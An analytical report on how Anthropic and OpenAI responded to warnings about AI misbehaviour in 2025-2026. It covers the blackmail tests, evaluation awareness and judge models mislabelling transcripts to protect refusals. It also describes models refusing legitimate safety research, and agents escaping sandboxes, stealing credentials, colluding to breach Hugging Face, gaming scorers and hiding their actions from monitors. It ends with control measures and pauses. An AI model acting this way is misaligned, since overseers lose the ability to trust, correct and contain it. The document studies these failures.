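Anthropic also ran a broader automated assessment that none of the copies had been trained on. Training on scenarios like the test, even with the larger set, did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, and the copy trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

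This is experimental evidence of a scenario patch, and Anthropic had already released two models with one. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenarios. The first model in Anthropic's run of perfect scores had been trained on scenarios closely resembling the test.

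From Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic used broader methods. It trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on this material reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic also added tools to its safety exercises, which helped a little even though the model didn't need to use them.

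The experiments show that the quality of the training material mattered as much as teaching reasons instead of answers. In the last step of producing the advice chats, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%, barely better than with no extra training. They say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

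Anthropic's response became broader, going from a patch in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a much more general fix in Claude Opus 4.5. It is also clearly linked to the warning, because the company names the blackmail finding as one of the failures that led it to change its safety training. But Anthropic designed the training, the scenarios and the broader assessment itself, and it says its audits still cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

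### When a model recognises the exam

Evaluation awareness can make even a good result on a held-out test misleading. For example, a model might misbehave in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 18%. If its successor has the same tendency but recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 2%, even though both models misbehave 20% of the time in real use. The improvement would appear on new tests as well as old ones, so it would look like a general fix.

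The risk is particularly high for a famous test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that finished pretraining before Anthropic published the June 2025 study, so the pretraining data could not have included accounts of the scenario. More recent training data may well include many.

Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate therefore seems to have depended at least partly on the model recognising the test, though the suppression may have been incomplete or had side effects. Still, 7% is far below the 96% for Claude Opus 4, which suggests that most of the improvement in that scenario did not come from recognising the test.

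Tests that the developers did not run also show an improvement. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios, under five kinds of instruction. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic had substantially reduced the behaviour in their latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But the latest models appeared to be very good at telling tests from real use, and the researchers had not tried making their prompts look more like a real deployment.

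### New scenarios for newer models

A better way to check a fix's breadth is to look for misbehaviour that nobody trained against. Lynch and colleagues, who included staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, did this with models released up to the summer of 2026. They wrote new scenarios, had an AI auditor play them out, and ran each one 20 times per model.

In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the Claude models sabotaged it secretly, but several interfered openly without permission, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 8. With only 20 runs, a model that secretly sabotaged the experiment 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of never doing so in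 the test.

The Claude models did worse as judges of other models. The researchers showed them 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. When told that the company would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4% of the time. When told that the company would instead train against the transcripts labelled compliant, it answered wrongly 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were the same, so the difference must have come from what the model expected the label to do.

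A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced these errors. Giving the judges a way to decline also helped, but Claude Opus 4.8 still chose the wrong label 16.7% of the time instead of declining openly.

Apollo had found that the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 also tended to deceive people for a good cause. Training against blackmail might not remove that tendency, and teaching a model to reason about ethics might even strengthen it, though nobody has shown this.

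Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these results. They searched deliberately for failures, tailored some scenarios to particular models, and chose transcripts about values that Claude models seem especially inclined to defend. The results don't measure how common these failures are in real use, but they do show that a model can score perfectly on the blackmail test and still fail in other situations the test was supposed to represent.

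### The UK institute's tests of Claude

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues had criticised this kind of research, also tested Claude models for sabotage. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute made each model a coding assistant in a simulated AI company and assigned it safety research, some of it aimed at limiting the autonomy of future models. A model with a goal of protecting itself or its successors would have had a reason to do this work badly.

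The testers found no sabotage by any of the three models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to take part, citing concerns about the direction of the research or about being involved in their own training. An open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage, but it is still a problem if a company needs the model's help with safety work.

The institute also tried to make its tests harder to recognise. It took real coding tasks that its staff had given to Claude and ran them in the simulated company. The models could not reliably tell these runs from the originals, so the simulated setting was fairly convincing. But when asked to compare the sabotage tests with ordinary work, the models could still reliably pick out the tests, apparently because the tasks were unusual. This does not prove that they recognised the tests while taking them, when nobody was asking.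 Summerfield and colleagues had warned against treating an ability to sort transcripts as proof of such awareness.

UK AISI called the results encouraging but noted that its methods could miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success. The institute did not test for blackmail, so its findings support Anthropic's claim of a general improvement only indirectly. It also tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get Anthropic's broader training, rather than the version Anthropic released.

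## Claude Mythos Preview: access restricted, but for which reason?

The public could use Bing's chatbot, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 despite the warnings about them. In April 2026, however, Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. By then it had caught earlier versions of the model breaking rules and, in a few cases, covering up what they had done, but the main reason it gave for restricting access was the model's skill at hacking.

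### Who received the model, and why so few

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The terms limited use to cybersecurity work, such as finding and repairing flaws in their own code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements first.

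Mythos Preview could find and exploit *zero-day* vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers) in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw it found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. Criminals could use the same skills, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided against general release "largely due to these capabilities."

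The warning concerned what the model could do rather than how it behaved. Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so outsiders could not have used the policy to predict it.

There is some evidence that the cyber explanation wasn't an afterthought. A draft blog post leaked before the announcement, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft already warned of models that could exploit vulnerabilities far faster than defenders could respond. But Anthropic presumably wrote the draft for publication, so it is evidence of what the company planned to say rather than what its executives discussed.

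### What earlier versions did inside Anthropic

Anthropic noticed during training that the model would be unusually capable, and it added a new check before letting staff use the model widely. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version away from its internal coding tools while a team ran about a dozen kinds of test. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic made the model available to staff on 24 February.

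The worst behaviour appeared after that. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. One version was asked to stop an evaluation job and shut down other people's jobs as well, despite warnings to be careful. Others searched for login credentials that staff had deliberately kept from them. In a separate test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a secured computer and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

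In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions took an action they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. One version obtained the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method. Instead of reporting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that its submitted answer should not be suspiciously accurate.

Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It compared Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs. This is how Anthropic could call Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

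Anthropic adjusted its training several times with these incidents in mind. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but the company had not seen it do anything as severe, or clearly cover anything up. That is encouraging, but only six weeks passed between the first internal use and the system card, and earlier versions were in use for part of that time. Clear cover-ups were also already very rare. Anthropic's automated monitoring had found them in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so the company would need about three million transcripts from the final version, with no cover-ups, to be 95% confident that its rate was below one in a million.

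Anthropic acknowledged that the 24-hour check had missed the most worrying behaviour. The tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. It also acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

### Restricted access was a poor answer to recklessness

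The word "largely" allows for other reasons, but Anthropic did not cite the misbehaviour when it explained the restriction. Its reasoning about the model's behaviour favoured release, because it judged that the benefits, especially for defensive security, justified "seemingly-manageable risks". It responded to the misbehaviour by retraining the model and urging partners not to use it where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

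Restricting outside access changed little inside Anthropic, where the incidents had happened and staff continued to use the model widely. It also did not keep the model away from sensitive systems. Anthropic estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

The restriction still reduced the risk somewhat, since fewer people were using the model and many of them were security professionals who might notice something odd. Anthropic left the dangers of external use out of its risk assessment because so few outsiders had access. The restriction, which the company had adopted mainly for another reason, therefore helped support its low estimate of the risk from misalignment, and a general release would remove that support.

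*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should see Mythos Preview primarily as a warning about losing control of AI, not about misuse. The incidents make this a reasonable case, because vetting customers cannot screen out a fault in the model. Anthropic would reply that its assessment would probably have caught a model with coherent bad intentions. A post on Redwood Research's blog questioned how reliable that assessment was, but said models at this level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case.

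### Was the model simply too expensive to sell?

A company that could not afford to serve a large model to millions of people would also restrict access, and it might prefer to cite safety. In June, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* still called Mythos Preview the most expensive major model on the market. Anthropic had other possible motives too. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and withholding it makes it harder for rivals to train models on its answers.

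The terms of access fit the cyber explanation better than a chip shortage. A developer short of chips could have raised the price or capped each customer's usage, and would have had little reason to care whether customers used the model for security or for tax law. A shortage also makes the free usage harder to explain, although a fixed budget for about 50 organisations is much easier to plan for than demand from the whole public.

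The best evidence came on 9 June, when Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and only trusted partners could use it. ITPro reported the same price for both, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview. The two forms shared one underlying model and should have cost about the same to serve, so cost can't explain why Mythos 5 stayed restricted.

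The pair is also informative about behaviour. If the underlying model was prone to reckless shortcuts, Anthropic gave both the public and the partners a model with that fault. The two groups differed in how much help they could get with subjects such as hacking.

None of this settles why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, because by June the company had both a cheaper model and better safeguards. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its computing capacity and serving costs for those months, with a dated record of the release options it considered. If it had spare capacity in April and turned away customers who would have paid full price for other kinds of work, cost was not the constraint. If it had planned a safeguarded public version and dropped it for lack of chips, cost mattered a great deal. Without those records, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic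 restricted the model mainly because of the hacking risk, and that the expense of serving it made the risk easier to act on.

### The safeguards that made general release acceptable

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would require highly robust safeguards, and that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop" them. A week later it released Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as saying its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

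Anthropic can hardly have developed these safeguards in a week, and it later said that it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. A charitable reading is that the earlier post called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, while those on Fable 5 were strong but blocked many harmless requests. Still, anyone who relied on the 2 June post to learn Anthropic's plans would have been badly misled. Fortune (2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing. That suggests a commercial motive for releasing the model, but it isn't evidence that the filing determined the date.

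The main safeguards were *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's replies. They looked for hacking, potentially dangerous biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its output. When a classifier detected one of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and said this policy hurt its standing with customers.

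Before launch, outside testers looked for *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting the model that get around these safeguards. They especially sought a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help. A programme that paid outsiders to find one produced none in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards.

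This was far better confirmation than Anthropic had when it launched Claude Opus 4. But the public account of the results comes from Anthropic, and the attacks tested whether a person could misuse Fable 5, not whether the model would act recklessly on its own. Because the classifiers check replies as well as requests, they might stop the model if it began writing an attack to get past an obstacle, but they would be much less likely to detect it deleting the wrong files.

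### Who took Fable 5 offline

Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Digital Today, citing Politico, reported that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 24 hours and that Anthropic declined. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks similarly said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic mentions no such request in its posts about the suspension.

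On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

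The government required the suspension, so Anthropic's compliance is not evidence that it heeded a warning. Amazon reported the jailbreak after launch, so the report wasn't a pre-release warning. If the accounts of the earlier request are accurate, Anthropic itself rejected the finding.

It may have been right to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models could find the vulnerabilities that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. The security researcher Katie Moussouris told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that all AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way. Officials had a different complaint. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export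 controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had not taken the request for fixes seriously enough, given what the government had expected before the launch.

We can't tell from the end of the controls who was right, because Anthropic changed the product in the meantime. It trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. That figure covers only the technique Anthropic was trying to stop, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

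The episode will make later cases harder to judge. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. When a developer delays such a model, outsiders will need to ask whether it chose to wait or the government told it to.

### The two warnings under the five tests

Anthropic did much better on the warning about hacking than on the one about behaviour.

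| Test | Skill at hacking | Reckless behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Strong. Anthropic named it as the main reason for restricting access. | Good for the retraining, but absent for the restriction. |
| Difference | Strong. Anthropic sold no model of this class to the public for nine weeks. | Moderate. Anthropic changed the training and cautioned partners, but kept using the model widely. |
| Breadth | Fairly good. Testers found no universal jailbreak, but Amazon soon found a narrow one. | Partial. The severe incidents stopped, but milder recklessness remained. |
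| Confirmation | Good. Outsiders attacked the safeguards before launch. | Weak. Outsiders tested some versions, with mixed results. |
| Persistence | Good so far. In October 2026 Anthropic still vetted security professionals for its strongest hacking tools. | Doubtful. In July Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 had broken into real organisations during tests. |

Confirmation is the weakest entry for behaviour. Andon Labs, an outside tester, gave earlier versions of Mythos Preview a single goal in a competitive setting and found that they acted more aggressively than Claude Opus 4.6. Another external test started models partway through a task in which they appeared to have already begun sabotaging their safeguards, and Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Anthropic published both results, but neither supports its claim that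 retraining greatly improved the model or covers the long working sessions in which the worst incidents occurred.

A restriction on what the model was allowed to do could have addressed the warning about behaviour. For example, Anthropic could have barred its partners and its own staff from letting Mythos Preview work unsupervised on important systems until an outside tester had checked the final version in long sessions. It advised its partners to be cautious about such use, but left the decision to them.

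## Training and internal use paused, then resumed: OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026

Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview widely inside the company after earlier versions had broken rules there. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped its staff from using one of its own models. In summer 2026, both companies also paused other work after models got past the limits meant to contain them, and both resumed most of it within weeks.

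### The long-horizon model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous geometry conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked entrants to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox* (a closed-off computing environment) and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem, and after a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing.

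According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. It then wrote new tests based on them, trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines, which some security teams would probably rate as more severe.

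The response was clearly linked to the incidents, and staff temporarily lost the use of a very capable model. The evidence for how broadly the response works is weaker, because the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about.

OpenAI added on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring limited access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. The statement may still have been accurate, because it concerned staff using the long-horizon model, while the break-in came from a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had applied its new safeguards to only one kind of work.

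### Missed signs before the Hugging Face break-in

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the break-in to the spring. In May, some agents in training received tasks they could not finish with the tools they had, such as completing a spreadsheet from files they could not open. They looked for other ways to get what they needed and began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May, some had used that service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed part of this at about the same time.

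On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the service failed under the load. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, closed the routes the agents had used and told the service's developer about the flaw.

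OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they took credentials and private data. OpenAI did not notice until a new alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several of these signs as ones OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. Its fix of 5 and 6 July was a correction in the FDA's sense. The responders treated the episode as a break-in and closed the security hole, but they did not treat it as evidence about the models. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered.

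OpenAI later found that the test itself was a large part of the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The July fix did not remove them, so the agents still had the same reason to look for a way out.

### The August pause

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, though it found one more version running on 29 July. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that it had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

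OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Some people in the industry also credited an open letter from employees of AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 of them had signed the letter, which asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development. The dates of the late July shutdowns link OpenAI's first steps to the break-in, but the letter or the evidence about Astra may have lengthened the pause.

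During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. This is better evidence of a changed plan than the two-week pause, because OpenAI will have to keep committing that computing power.

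OpenAI also calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, so the break-in is not an independent test of it. The monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which may omit the model's motives, as METR had noted about Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

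OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Ten days earlier it had said that it would first use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had restarted the run because new safety and security requirements were in place. The post includes encouraging test results for Astra, but OpenAI did not present them as the evidence that justified the restart, and it published no threshold that the evidence had to meet.

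### What METR and Redwood could see

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

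The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. When they told OpenAI that their data was incomplete, it invited them back and gave them more. But OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from what they published. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked it. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. They acknowledged that not wanting to deter other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions.

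The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, and Wijk and colleagues published their report two days before the large run restarted. The report is therefore good evidence of what went wrong, but it does not show whether OpenAI had fixed it.

Wijk and colleagues also gave a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues thought they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents were seeking a score rather than pursuing a longer-term plan. But hiding the answers better would help only if the agents were looking for answers, because agents trying to fool the scorer would probably attack something else instead.

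The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had seen changed the logs its monitors read. The two findings may concern different records, but somebody should reconcile them, because monitors can miss what an agent did if the agent can alter the logs.

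METR has argued for deeper investigations to establish whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the root cause. Six days was enough for a narrower inquiry, but according to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that the deeper ones could take weeks or months.

### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions. It had to identify a person from a set of clues, and its search tool was returning unrelated results. It found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In an account quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI said it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

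The first assumption was wrong. The second seems to have held, since an alert reached a human reviewer while the run was still going. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the August rule covered this kind of alert, OpenAI took about five times as long as it had said it would.

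OpenAI permanently stopped training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised this behaviour. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer.

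OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure counts from the incident. If the wider pause began on 25 September, it lasted six days.

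OpenAI made good use of the pause by setting teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's setup that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed what they found. It reported that agents had no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are hard to use or that its monitors would detect.

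On 22 October METR and Redwood reported on a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

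### Anthropic's incidents and pauses

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment, although they had been told in their instructions that they had no access. In one case the fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it was allowed to use the internet.

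Although the models had been told that everything around them was simulated, which partly excuses their attacks on real systems, Anthropic thought they might have explained away evidence that the systems were real. It also called their willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task recklessness. It had described both faults in earlier system cards.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk RL environments (the simulated tasks in which a model trains) for several weeks. The company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By 31 August, the outside and internal tests had resumed, as had most of the RL training. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until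 staff could review them by hand, and others until Anthropic had improved the monitor.

Anthropic also revealed two earlier interventions. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that produced them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put them back only after fixing them. These are good examples of a developer giving up work or time to act on a warning in private, but the only public record of them is Anthropic's own account.

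During the spring work, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings about an environment as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. The security effort also focused too little on tests, especially those run by outsiders, where the July incidents happened.

To find out how much flawed environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is evidence that rewarding cheating can produce the behaviour seen in the summer's incidents, and therefore that repairing the environments addresses a cause. The results are less reassuring about the public models, because Claude models had already broken into real systems by then.

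### Who decided that work could restart

| Paused work | Condition for restarting | Who judged it met | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | No condition published beforehand. OpenAI replayed old failures with new safeguards. | OpenAI | No outside review mentioned |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, to 7 July | No condition published. Responders had rebuilt the service. | OpenAI | Nothing at the time |
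| OpenAI's RL, for two weeks, and its largest run, to 28 August | Stronger safeguards and, for the large run, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | METR and Redwood studied the break-in, not the remedies |
| OpenAI's most capable models, to 1 October | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attacks on its own defences | OpenAI | METR and Redwood had not verified fixes for the weaknesses they found earlier |
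| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | New safeguards and, for outside testers, a commitment to new practices | Anthropic | METR review planned |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | A new monitor or a manual review | Anthropic | METR review planned |

None of this work needed outside approval to restart. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee reviewed the remedial work after the break-in, but the company has not named the person or group that approved each restart. Its remedial plan is to have it specify who may approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear before.

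The September condition was the most useful to outsiders because OpenAI published it before restarting and it was specific enough to check. The public learned of the condition for the earlier two-week pause at the same time as it learned that the condition had been met. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

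### Was it the same model each time?

At least three OpenAI models, and probably more, were involved in these incidents. The research model that led the Hugging Face attack resembles the long-horizon model in that OpenAI trained both to be persistent and kept both internal, but the published descriptions do not establish that they are the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol, already available to the public in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part. On 19 July a third model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using material left over from the earlier attack. OpenAI says Astra itself was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

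OpenAI has not named the September model. It stopped all training and use of the main Hugging Face model and its derivatives on 25 July, so the September model was probably a different one.

OpenAI's description of the model mainly responsible also changed. On 21 July OpenAI called it a "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it described the model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. If the later description is right, OpenAI did not give up a planned product when it shut the model down. Retiring one model could not have solved the problem anyway, because several had shown the same behaviour.

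### What a repeated incident shows

A second incident after a fix may mean the fix was too narrow. It may also come from an unrelated fault, or from better monitoring that catches what the company used to miss. Suppose agents break out of their sandboxes in 10 runs one month and monitors catch 2 of them. If a fix cuts the number to 5 and better monitors catch 4, outsiders hear of twice as many incidents even though the behaviour is half as common.

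Better monitoring clearly explains some of the bad news from OpenAI. The incidents on government websites happened in the summer but came to light in September. By late October, after a wider review of past activity, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Incidents that happened before the August changes are not evidence that those changes failed, even if they were announced later.

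In July, agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming, and OpenAI overlooked it for 11 days. The first fix was too narrow and failed the persistence test almost immediately, so the monitoring lapse can't explain how the agents got back on.

The September incident is harder to classify. It was new in terms of network security, because the agent used a gap that had played no part in the July attack. But the model's behavior was much the same as in May and July. An agent could not finish its task with the tools it had, so it went outside its limits to do so. This behavior is more useful than the specific gap for predicting the next incident, since a large computer system will always have another gap. OpenAI has a difficult problem, because the persistence that leads agents to look for gaps also makes them good at hard tasks. In preliminary experiments, it found that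 the instructions and tools it uses in its products could cut attacks on surrounding systems more than a hundredfold, so how staff set up the model does affect this tendency.

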